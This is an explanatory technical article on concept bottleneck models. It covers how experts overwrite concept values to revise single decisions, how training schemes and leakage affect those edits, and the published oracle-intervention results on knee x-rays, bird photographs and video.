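# Revising individual model decisions through interpretable intermediate variables

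## What does it mean to revise one decision through an intermediate variable?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a set of named, human-readable quantities, called concepts, and then computes its decision from those estimates alone. A model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays might estimate whether the bone has a spur and how far the joint space has narrowed, then compute a severity grade from those estimates. A radiologist who sees that one of the estimates is wrong can overwrite it and have the model recompute the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. It affects only that patient's grade and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

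Most neural networks don't allow this kind of revision. They compute the grade from the pixels through thousands of unnamed internal values, so a radiologist who disagrees with the grade can reject it but cannot correct the one observation that was wrong and keep the rest.

The two-stage design is older than the name "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained yes/no classifiers for describable aspects of a face and used their outputs to verify identity. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put a layer of 85 attributes between the image and the predicted animal, so that a system could recognise a species from a written description without any training photographs of it. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than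 such systems. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They gave modern image networks a concept layer and studied what happens when someone edits it, which the earlier work had not explored. A survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), *What's in the Bottle?*, includes two papers on these models from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

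### Encoder and readout

Write x for the input, c for the true concept values and y for the correct decision. The encoder, g, maps the input to estimated concept values, ĉ = g(x), one number per concept. The readout, f, maps those numbers to a decision, so the whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The readout gets information about the x-ray x only through the concept values, which is why overwriting one of them can change the decision. The design works best when the true concepts determine the correct decision. When they don't, the concept set is incomplete, and some of the information the task needs has no named concept.

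Koh and colleagues built their knee model on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. The data cover 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard severity scale, which the researchers compressed to four levels. Ten concepts describe bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) on the inner and outer sides of the knee. The task suits the method because radiologists use these same features when they assign the grade.

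The original data had eighteen such features. The researchers dropped eight, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training x-rays showed no sign of them, which left the encoder too few positive examples to learn from. The model therefore has no number for cysts, so a radiologist who spots a cyst has nowhere to enter it.

They fine-tuned an image network pretrained on everyday photographs as the encoder, and trained a small three-layer network as the readout. Their other test case used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer as the readout.

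### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs examples that carry both labels, the concepts and the decision. Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the decision, with Σ summing over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

| Scheme | Encoder g minimises | Readout f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
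| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g frozen |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |

The weight λ, which only the joint scheme uses, sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to decision errors. As λ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle layer has meaningless names. As λ grows without limit, the encoder is trained only to predict the concepts, and the scheme becomes sequential training. In between, training may shift the concept estimates in whatever direction helps the decision. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds to get the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. These values don't transfer between tasks, since using 0.01 on the knee data made the concept estimates line up less well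 with the true concepts.

The training scheme matters for editing because it determines which concept values the readout was trained on. Under independent training, the readout is trained only on true concept values, which are what a correct edit supplies. Without edits, however, it has to work from the encoder's noisy estimates, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies this mismatch and lower accuracy as the scheme's main weaknesses. Under sequential training, the readout is trained on the encoder's estimates. If the encoder tends to give 0.7 when a spur is present, the readout learns to treat 0.7 as a spur, and a human's correction to 1 is an unfamiliar value. Joint training has the same problem, and its decision loss can also push extra information into the concept values (leakage, discussed later).

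Not everyone who cares about intervention trains the two parts independently. Knab and colleagues find that independent training is usually better for interventions but may require concept labels for both parts, and they see no dominant training scheme in the literature. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses joint training because it consistently outperformed the alternatives in the paper's experiments.

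### An intervention, step by step

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the encoder on the input to get ĉ.
2. Choose a set S of concepts to correct, and supply a value for each.
3. Put those values in place of the estimates, leaving all other estimates as they were. The result is a mixed vector, c̃, part human and part machine.
4. Run the readout on c̃ to get the new decision, f(c̃).

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this definition formally. The encoder does not run again, so in the plain version of the model the uncorrected concepts keep their values, even when the correction has made them implausible.

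For continuous concepts, as in the knee model, step 3 replaces the estimated number with the corrected one, which must be in the same units. Koh and colleagues rescaled each knee concept by its average and spread in the training set, so a zero in that model means "average", and a radiologist's "none" has to be converted the same way first.

Here is an invented example with two concepts, both on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and made-up weights:

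P(severe) = sigmoid(2·spur + 1.5·narrowing − 2)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an artefact on the x-ray looks like a spur, and the encoder returns 0.9 for spur and 0.2 for narrowing. The sum is 1.8 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.1, so P is 0.525. The radiologist recognises the artefact and sets spur to 0. The sum is now 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, and P falls to 0.154.

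If she had left the spur alone and set narrowing to 0 instead, the sum would have been −0.2 and P would have been 0.450. With a cut-off of one half, that edit would also have flipped the decision from severe to not severe, but it would have left the actual mistake in place. A flipped decision is therefore weak evidence that someone corrected the right variable.

Correcting a yes/no concept is more complicated when the readout takes logits, as it does in the bird models with sequential or joint training. A logit is the raw score that the sigmoid turns into a probability, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. A person who says "there is no spur" is asserting a probability of 0, but the logit for 0 is minus infinity, which no readout can use. Koh and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb based on the logits that the encoder gives the concept across the training set. They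 enter the 5th percentile of those logits to mark the concept absent and the 95th to mark it present. If the 5th percentile for some concept were −4 (again an invented figure), "absent" would enter the readout as −4, a probability of about 0.018. An independently trained readout doesn't need this conversion because it learned on zeros and ones.

The rule works tolerably, but Koh and colleagues themselves call it ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why edits helped their sequential and joint bird models less. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that it has no basis in probability theory. The right replacement value would be drawn from the distribution of logits the encoder produces when the concept is absent (or present), but an ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't define that distribution.

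Setting a concept to its 95th-percentile score can fail when the concept is rare. If only 3% of the training images contain the concept, and the encoder ranks the images perfectly, the 95th percentile still falls among the images without it. Marking the concept present would then insert a score typical of images that lack the concept but leave the encoder unsure. Koh and colleagues kept only bird attributes that hold for at least 10 of the 200 species, so the rarest are right at the 5% frequency below which this problem arises.

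One alternative is to feed in the readout probabilities instead of the logits, so that a person can enter 0 or 1 directly. Koh and colleagues tried this on the bird data and found that editing worked better, but accuracy without editing got worse. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* still used the percentile rule in 2025.

The number of edits also depends on whether concepts are counted singly or in groups. In the bird data, wing colour is a group of yes/no concepts, one for each colour. Answering "red" settles all of them at once, so Koh and colleagues change the group together and count one query. Shin and colleagues report results for both single concepts and groups, and the two counts are not interchangeable.

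Most published results come from oracle interventions, the standard test, in which a program rather than a human expert copies concept labels from the dataset into the model and treats them as correct. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the effect as the loss before the intervention minus the loss after it, so a positive value means the edits helped. These labels may differ from what a real expert would supply. In the bird data, for example, Koh and colleagues set the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even if its photograph shows otherwise.

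### What the edit does not tell anyone about the knee

In the invented example, setting spur to 0 lowered the model's predicted probability of severe arthritis from 0.525 to 0.154. This edit changes what the model computes, so it doesn't show what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed a real spur.

Correcting a concept can improve a prediction even if the concept doesn't cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues make this explicit with a hypothetical case in which swelling is strongly correlated with the arthritis grade but doesn't cause arthritis, so inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not change its grade. A model can still use swelling as evidence. If the encoder misses the swelling, correcting that value should improve the predicted grade, for the same reason that a doctor's diagnosis improves when someone points out a symptom she overlooked. The correction works because swelling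 is informative about the grade, and it would work equally well if arthritis caused the swelling.

A different experiment is to retouch the x-ray to remove the spur and then run the whole model again. This is closer to the "causal concept effect" described in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), which is the effect of a concept in the data on a classifier's output. Because the encoder runs again, the estimate for narrowing may change along with the one for spur. Retouching the picture and overwriting the number can give different results without either being wrong, because they answer different questions, both about the model rather than the patient.

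Some researchers want an edit to a concept to reflect cause and effect in the world, not only inside the model. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out that a lung cancer model with concepts for "smoker" and "cough" could be misread as implying that less coughing would mean less cancer. They arrange the concepts in a causal graph and compute each one from its causes, so that editing a concept also changes the concepts downstream of it. This prevents some misreadings, but the interpretation of an edit then depends on whether the graph is right. In their automated version, the graph comes from a search algorithm and a language model that consults background documents, and they do not claim to recover the true equations behind the data. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, an intervention can safely be read as showing what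 the model would have decided if its estimate of the concept had been different.

### Why a side task gives no handle

It is easy to build a network that predicts concepts but can't be corrected through them. The usual way is multi-task training, in which a shared body feeds one output for the grade and another for the concepts. Such a network may accurately output "bone spur: 0.9" next to its grade, but overwriting the 0.9 doesn't change the grade, because the grade is computed from the shared body and not from the concept output. This design had the lowest task error of all in Koh and colleagues' bird tests, so anyone who compares only accuracy can easily overlook that the grade can't be corrected through the concepts.

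In a halfway design, the final stage takes both the concepts and the input. Editing a concept then has some effect, but the direct route from the input, called a residual path, may carry the same mistake. If the artefact in the invented example adds 1 to the sum through such a path, then after the radiologist sets spur to 0, the sum is −0.7 and P is 0.332, more than twice the 0.154 that the same edit gave before. Her edit corrects the spur concept, but the artefact still affects the result through the residual path, which has no named variable for her to correct.

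### Where a change can go

Overwriting a concept value is one of four ways to act on the same error, and the other three also affect later patients. A developer can store the correction, as in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), which adds a memory of past mistakes and their fixes and reapplies a fix when a new input's encoding is similar enough. A developer can also change the readout weights, for instance by cutting the weight on spur from 2 to 1, or change the encoder weights so that artefacts of this sort no longer score 0.9. Changing the encoder suits poor concept detection, while changing the readout suits faulty reasoning over correct concepts. Knab and colleagues count the ability to tell these two faults apart among the architecture's advantages. The artefact is a detection fault. Halving the spur weight would mask it, but the output for a later patient with a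 real spur (spur 1, narrowing 0.2) would drop from 0.574 to 0.332, changing the classification from severe to not severe. Setting the spur value to 0 for the one x-ray avoids that risk but doesn't correct the next x-ray with the same artefact.

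## Does correcting a concept correct the decision, and how many corrections does it take?

Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten concepts in their knee model and cut its error by about a quarter. Their bird models needed many more corrections. In later experiments, the number of corrections needed has ranged from one to about two dozen, depending on the task, the readout and the order in which concepts were checked. Nearly all of this evidence comes from oracle interventions.

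### Knees

The knee error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the three training schemes had errors between 0.418 and 0.435, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary end-to-end network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

The two concepts were the same for every x-ray because Koh and colleagues set the order of correction in advance. They corrected each of the ten concepts alone on a held-out validation set and ranked them by how much the predicted grade improved. On the test x-rays, they corrected the top concept, then the top two, and so on.

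The independent scheme improved the most, going from the highest error of the three before any correction to the lowest after all ten. This is consistent with its readout having been trained on true concept values, which the corrections supply.

Two variants did worse. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which puts little weight on getting the concepts right, had slightly higher error after the corrections than before (the next section discusses why setting a concept to its true value can do damage). When the researchers replaced the three-layer readout with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though the error before any correction was about the same. They could not explain this result, which is awkward because a linear readout is the easiest kind for a person to inspect. It also shows that a model's response to corrections has to be tested directly, because it can't be predicted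 from ordinary accuracy scores.

Koh and colleagues took the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and a third stepped in for certain disagreements, but a single radiologist supplied most of the concept values. The program was therefore entering roughly what one radiologist would enter, and the model's predictions moved closer to a grade that at least two had read. The researchers add that only a more careful study with people could show whether the combination does better.

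One detail of the dataset weakens the hint. Radiologists recorded spurs and sclerosis only for participants who had a grade of at least 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, which affects eight of the ten concepts. These "true" zeros are assumptions based on the grade, so a program that copies them into the model passes along some information about the answer. It is unclear how much of the drop to 0.3 depends on this.

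### Birds, and why their labels flatter the result

On the bird photographs, corrections also raised accuracy substantially, again most for the independent model, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The program picked the groups at random, so many of its corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird shown. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) later found that their baseline bird model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph, out of 28 possible groups, to get from about 68% accuracy to 90%.

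Even these results are optimistic because of how the concept labels were made. The original annotations were noisy because a single crowdworker, who was not a birding expert, judged each attribute in each photograph. One worker might call a belly "red" and another might call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues reduced the noise with the majority vote described earlier, which gives every photograph of a species the same 112 values.

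The cleaned list more or less identifies the species. To correct the model's concepts for a photograph of a crow, the program looks up the species and copies part of the crow list into the concept layer. Each copied group of concepts rules out more of the 200 species. These corrections draw on the answer the model is supposed to find, whereas a real birder would have only the photograph.

Suppose the males of a species are red, the females are brown, and most of the photographs show males. The label for every bird of that species is then "red". A birder looking at a female would truthfully enter "brown", but if the readout was trained on the cleaned labels, its training data never paired "brown" with that species. The oracle enters "red" and gets the species right. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that sex, age and hidden body parts break the assumption that all birds of a species look alike.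 They handled hidden parts by using the dataset's record of what is visible, so the oracle doesn't report the colour of a belly that is out of frame. They did not correct for sex or age, and they still assumed that experts never misidentify a concept.

The knee data don't have this problem, because each x-ray has its own concept labels and two knees with the same grade can have different bone spurs. The knee result is therefore the better evidence of the two, despite the filled-in zeros, but most later work reports results on birds.

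### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to build models that respond better to corrections. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, did so by penalizing leakage during training. Their measure is mutual information, written I(A;B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With X for the input, Z for the encoder's internal representation, C for the concepts and Y for the decision, training maximises

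I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β·I(X;C).

The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the encoder's representation and help predict the decision. The last term penalizes concept values that carry other details of the image, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Computing these quantities exactly is impractical, so the researchers tried two approximations.

To test the result, the researchers had a program correct randomly chosen groups of concepts, and they averaged over five repetitions. They summarised each curve of accuracy against the number of corrected groups by its average height, (1/n)·Σ a(i), where a(i) is the accuracy after i of the n groups have been corrected. On the birds, this average was 54.4 for a jointly trained model without the penalty and 65.6 with the better approximation. On Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes,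 the corresponding averages were 84.8 and 92.2.

The bird figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same kind of model has an accuracy of 70.8% without corrections, so an average of 54.4 means that random corrections lowered its accuracy for much of the curve. Galliamov and colleagues do report dips in the middle of the curve and attribute them to leakage. But the improved model starts at 72.7%, and they describe its accuracy as rising with every corrected group, so its average can't be as low as 65.6. The two measurements must differ in some way the paper doesn't make clear, so the gap between the models is probably more reliable than either average.

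They also replaced some of the bird concepts with random values to see how much the benefit depends on good concepts. With 32 concepts corrupted, the improved model was still ahead, at 52.9 against 46.1. With 64 corrupted, more than half of the set, it was slightly behind, at 30.5 against 32.1, which suggests that cleaner concept values help little when the concepts carry no information about the bird.

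#### A control that shuffles the labels

A rise in accuracy after correcting concepts doesn't prove that their meaning mattered, because raising any few concept values might have helped. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility. Its model builds on CLIP, a network that matches images with texts. The model computes one list of concept values from the image and another from each class name, then chooses the class whose list best matches the image's.

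Their main edit adds a fixed amount to every concept that the labels mark as present. Because it doesn't overwrite the concept's value, it isn't an intervention in the strict sense. For the control, they shuffled the labels among the concepts, keeping the number of boosted concepts per image and how often each concept occurs overall. They ran these edits on the full test sets, 50,000 images from ImageNet (a general collection of photographs) and 5,790 bird images.

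| Edit to the image's concept values | ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Mild boost to the labelled concepts | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| The same boost with shuffled labels | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| A boost four times as strong | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Full replacement by the labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |

The shuffled boost did not help on ImageNet and badly hurt the bird results, so the gain depends on boosting the right concepts. The last row is more troubling, because full replacement is the closest of these edits to what Koh and colleagues did, and it lowered the ImageNet score by 32 points. Shi and colleagues point out that yes/no labels discard the strength of each concept and give the matching step values unlike any in its training. The labels also mark a concept as absent when the labelling software didn't report it. People audited a sample of strongly active concepts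 that the software had never searched for, and found 72.9% of them visible in the image.

This study also counts the decisions that got worse. An accuracy curve shows only the net change, but both counts matter to anyone who cares about individual decisions. On ImageNet, the mild boost fixed 41% of the wrong decisions and turned 2.7% of the right ones wrong. Because far more decisions were right initially, that means roughly 3,750 were fixed and 1,090 made wrong. On the bird dataset, about 830 were fixed and 440 made wrong, which is more than one new mistake for every two fixes.

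The gain may also be overstated. To label a training image, Shi and colleagues used an object detector that searched only for concepts a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, then the label "present" contains information about the class. Another of their measurements suggests that this matters. On ImageNet, deleting every concept that wasn't on the true class's list, without correcting any values, raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as the boost did. The shuffled control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling destroys the information about the class along with the meaning of the concepts.

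#### Corrections in video

In a video, a person must also choose when a correction applies. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that cuts a video into short windows and scores every concept in each one. A person can change a concept's score throughout the video or only in individual windows. Either edit affects only that video.

The researchers edited by hand 30 misclassified videos from each of two datasets, Breakfast (ten kinds of food preparation) and HMDB51 (51 kinds of human motion). They chose only videos whose true class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes. The table gives the share of these videos that the model then classified correctly.

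| Edits allowed | Breakfast, whole video | Breakfast, single entries | HMDB51, whole video | HMDB51, single entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| 3 | 57% | 17% | 70% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 83% | 30% |

Part of the gap arises because changing four concepts across a whole video alters many more entries than changing four individual entries. The way the model combines windows also contributes. It pools each class's scores over time with a soft maximum, τ·log Σ exp(s/τ), where s is the score in one window and τ controls the sharpness. In an invented video with three windows that each score 3 for the wrong class, the pooled score is 4.10 when τ is 1. Lowering one window's score to 0 reduces the pooled score only to 3.72, because the other two windows still score 3. Lowering all three to 0 reduces it to 1.10.

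Correcting a single entry can be enough when the misleading evidence is brief. In one clip from a third dataset, someone scoops something up, but the model classified the action as pretending to scoop. Setting "pouring" to zero in only the first window corrected the decision.

These repair rates are not comparable with the oracle results. The editors worked by hand on errors selected for being close to right, and on Breakfast the top five classes are half of all the classes. The rates also count decisions that changed to the right class even if the edited value was correct before the edit. In one example, the model classified a clip of someone applying lipstick as shaving a beard, and setting "barber chair" to zero fixed the decision. Knab and colleagues explain that this concept had activated because the person was sitting down, so the edit seems to have removed a real mistake, but the percentages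 don't show how often edits did this.

A separate test on Breakfast does show that the decisions depend on the concepts. Zeroing the four most influential concepts left only 2.8% of the decisions unchanged, while zeroing four random ones left 90.9% unchanged.

### Choosing the next concept to check

A radiologist can check ten concepts, but an emergency room doctor, or a birder with 28 groups, would want to check only the few that matter. Several rules exist for choosing them.

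Picking concepts at random, as Koh and colleagues did for birds, requires no preparation but wastes many checks. A fixed order, as in the knee experiment, directs the radiologist to concepts that matter on average, but it requires a labelled validation set and starts with the same concept even when the encoder got that one right.

An uncertainty rule orders the concepts to check separately for each input. The person checks the concept whose estimate is closest to 0.5, then the next closest. Singhi and colleagues found that this rule clearly beat random choice and used it in their main experiments. However, it can select a concept that is uncertain but irrelevant to the decision.

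A rule based on expected effect takes the readout into account. For each concept, it computes how much the decision changes when the concept is set to 1 and when it is set to 0, then weights each change by the encoder's probability for that value. In the invented knee example from the previous section, the encoder gave 0.9 for spur and 0.2 for narrowing, and the probability of severe arthritis was 0.525.

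- Checking the spur would most likely confirm it and move the probability by 0.05. With a chance of 0.1 it would reveal an error and move it by 0.37. The expected change is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.08.
- Checking the narrowing would move the probability by 0.26 with a chance of 0.2 and by 0.07 with a chance of 0.8. The expected change is about 0.11.

Under this rule, the radiologist checks the narrowing first. The same is true under the uncertainty rule, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. But the mistake was the spur. Both rules rely on the encoder's probabilities, and neither is good at finding errors that the encoder makes with confidence. A fixed order that happened to start with spurs would have done better here, as would a radiologist who used the x-ray to decide what to check.

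*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) ranks concepts by how unevenly they affect the classes. In a linear readout, concept j contributes w_kj·ĉ_j to class k, which is its weight for that class times its estimated value. The concept's score is the variance of the size of this contribution across the classes. The idea is that a concept can change which class wins only if it adds more to some classes than to others.

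They got better rankings by first training a set of small decision trees to imitate the readout. Each path through a tree combines up to three concepts, which a person checks together as one "interaction". On the bird images, and on a variant with different backgrounds at test time, making corrections in the order the trees ranked them improved accuracy much more than following the linear ranking. When the trees also served as the readout, accuracy before any corrections was lower, at 75.9% against 79.8% on the ordinary birds, but the trees were more accurate after three corrected interactions. With changed backgrounds, they were more accurate after one, and seven brought them to the same accuracy as thirty did for the linear readout.

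Seven interactions can involve up to 21 concepts, so "seven corrections" could understate the number of concepts corrected. The comparison also changes both the readout and the way corrections are entered. The trees take yes/no values, while the linear readout needs the percentile rule for its logits. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the simpler yes/no input.

They also tried the rankings on news articles and restaurant reviews, using a small set of wrong decisions whose concepts three doctoral students had labeled. The trees' ranking repaired more of these errors in fewer steps. The linear ranking did worse than random choice, and its formula probably contributed to this. Where "absent" means a value near 0, a concept that the encoder missed adds almost nothing to any class's score, so it is ranked near the bottom however much correcting it would change the decision.

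### Letting one correction update the others

White wings and white bellies tend to go together, but correcting a plain model's estimate of one leaves its estimate of the other unchanged. Singhi and colleagues say this is largely why bird models need so many corrections. Their method, concept realignment, adds a small network called the realigner that revises the remaining estimates after each correction.

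1. Run the encoder to get the original estimates.
2. Choose the concept whose estimate is closest to 0.5, and have the person supply its true value.
3. Put all the values supplied so far into the original estimates.
4. Run the realigner on the result to get a new estimate for every concept.
5. Put the person's values back in, so that the realigner can't overwrite them.
6. Either use the new estimates to choose the next concept and return to step 3, or stop and run the readout on them.

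The realigner learns from simulated sequences of corrections on the training set. Training penalizes the difference between the realigner's output and the true concept values after each correction, averaged over the sequence. This requires no labels beyond those the original model needed, and a developer can add a realigner to a finished model without changing the encoder or the readout.

The table shows how many corrections per image sequentially trained models needed to reach a given target. Concept loss is the error in the concept estimates.

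| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 93.9% accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals, 98% accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| Birds, a tenfold cut in concept loss | 23 | 11 |
| Animals, a tenfold cut in concept loss | more than 60 | about 16 |

Realignment reduced the number of corrections needed to fix the decision by a third or a little more. The reduction is larger when measured by concept loss, presumably because the readout can often predict the right class while some concepts are still wrong.

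Much of the benefit comes from step 6, choosing the next concept from the realigned estimates. When the researchers kept the realigner but chose concepts by the original estimates, the improvement shrank considerably. This makes sense because a birder who has just confirmed white wings shouldn't use the next check on a white belly that the realigner has already filled in. The realigner's training should also match how people will choose concepts. A realigner trained on uncertainty-based choices still helped when a program picked concepts at random, but less than one trained on random picks. A more elaborate realigner that tracked the order of the corrections added little improvement.

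The choice of training scheme can matter more than realignment. On the bird dataset, Singhi and colleagues report that realignment raised the sequential model's area under the accuracy curve from 2,461 to 2,511. Their independently trained model, whose readout is trained on true concept values, scored 2,653 without realignment and 2,678 with it. When true concept values are available for training, it makes sense to try independent training before realignment.

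Stochastic concept bottleneck models also pass a correction on to related concepts, but they build the relationship into the model's output. Such a model predicts a joint probability distribution over the concepts' logits, typically a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. When a person fixes concept 1 at the value a, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new mean for concept 2:

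new μ₂ = μ₂ + (σ₁₂ / σ₁₁)·(a − μ₁).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the original means, σ₁₁ is the variance of concept 1, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two concepts. The update follows from the distribution, so no separate realigner is needed.

In the knee example, the spur estimate of 0.9 is a logit of about 2.2, and the narrowing estimate of 0.2 is a logit of about −1.4. Suppose the spur logit has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the narrowing logit, and the radiologist marks the spur as absent by entering a logit of −4. This lowers the spur logit by 6.2 and the narrowing logit by half as much, to about −4.5, so the probability of narrowing drops from 0.2 to about 0.01. With the readout from the earlier example, the probability of severe arthritis is then 0.121, compared with 0.154 if the narrowing estimate is left unchanged.

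That is an improvement if the knee has no narrowing. But suppose the patient has a narrowed joint and no spur, and the encoder had correctly put the narrowing at 0.6. The same update would lower that estimate to about 0.06, so the radiologist's correct statement about the spur would make the narrowing estimate worse. Realignment carries the same risk, because it also learns which concepts usually occur together. The published averages show that such updates help more than they hurt across a test set. For an unusual patient, the radiologist should check what else changed after a correction.

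### What the oracle leaves out

An oracle test, in which a program supplies the correct value of every concept, is a good way to locate the fault when a model stays wrong. If the decisions are still poor, experts can't fix them by correcting concepts. Singhi and colleagues found this with a dataset of celebrity faces. Accuracy stayed below 38% even with all eight concepts corrected, and they concluded that the concepts don't contain enough information for the task.

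The test is worse at estimating how much work a person would have to do. In an oracle curve, a "correction" is any value that the program copies in, including values that were already right. Koh and colleagues' bird encoders get about 3% of the 112 concepts wrong, or three or four in a typical photograph. If the later bird model's encoder was about as accurate, most of the 13 corrections that took the model to 90% must have confirmed values that were already right. A birder who could see at a glance which estimates were wrong might need far fewer corrections, but one who had to go through the groups one at a time would need all 13 and would sometimes enter a wrong value.

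Corrections made by a program with access to the labels can't show whether people would notice the right errors and enter the right values. This is especially clear with the bird labels, because the program looks up the values by species, and a person who already knew the species wouldn't need the model.

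## Why can a true correction make a decision worse?

A radiologist can enter the right value for a concept and get a less accurate grade from the model. This section assumes that corrections are true. Researchers call it intervention harm when replacing predicted concepts with their true values raises the decision's expected error. Koh and colleagues' joint knee model with λ = 0.01 was an early example. Harm usually occurs because the readout has come to depend on information beyond the named concepts, and a correction either erases that information or is inconsistent with it.

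### When a concept value carries extra information

In an invented example, a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs using a single concept, "has fur", whose true value is 1 for every animal. The encoder outputs 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs, and the readout outputs "cat" for any value above 0.8 and "dog" otherwise, so every decision is right.

Now someone looks at a photograph of a dog, sees that it has fur, and replaces 0.7 with 1. Because 1 is above 0.8, the model classifies the dog as a cat. If half the photographs show dogs and the person makes this correction for every dog, the model classifies every animal as a cat, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

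Checking the encoder's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because with a cut-off of 0.5 it correctly detects fur in every photograph. The species can still be read from whether the estimate is 0.9 or 0.7. This is leakage, meaning that a concept's representation carries information beyond what the concept's true value contains. The true fur value has 0 bits of mutual information with the species, while the encoder's estimate has 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species with certainty.

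*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls this concepts-task leakage and distinguishes it from interconcept leakage, in which the estimate of one concept carries extra information about another. In the paper's example, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread). An estimate of grade may therefore include evidence about stage, even though doctors define and use the two separately.

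The cat and dog model leaks because its concept set is incomplete. Fur can't separate cats from dogs, and joint training rewards the encoder for passing along any information that can. A readout trained independently on true fur values would have been right only half the time from the start. The correction removes the leaked information, which leaves the leaky model no worse than a model without leakage.

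### An extra route that makes up for mistakes

A correction can also do harm when the concept set is complete. In another invented model, the right decision for a knee is "refer" exactly when there is a spur, and the encoder misreads 10% of the x-rays. A residual path carries a value, z, directly from the x-ray to the readout. After training, z is 1 on exactly the x-rays that the encoder misreads, and the readout flips the spur value whenever z is 1, so all of the model's decisions are right.

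A radiologist then opens one of the misread x-rays, which does show a spur.

| | Spur value | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her correction | 0 (wrong) | 1 | flipped to 1, refer (right) |
| After her correction | 1 (right) | 1 | flipped to 0, don't refer (wrong) |

If she corrects every x-ray, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Each correction that changes a value creates an error because z still indicates the mistake she has just fixed.

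A real network is unlikely to learn a rule this tidy. But joint training doesn't penalize such a rule, because the decision loss depends only on decisions made from uncorrected estimates.

### The first diagnoses

Researchers noticed leakage within about a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. Espinosa Zarlenga recounts the early work in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels an output depends on, to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. That year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a readout can use information about the decision, or about other concepts, in continuous values such as probabilities and logits. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues argued that corrections can have unpredictable effects on a leaky model, because overwriting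 a concept may also change the information hidden in it.

One remedy is to build a hard concept bottleneck model by training the two parts independently and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the readout. Values of 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the readout can't use the difference between them. This prevents leakage, but it limits accuracy to 50% in the cat and dog example.

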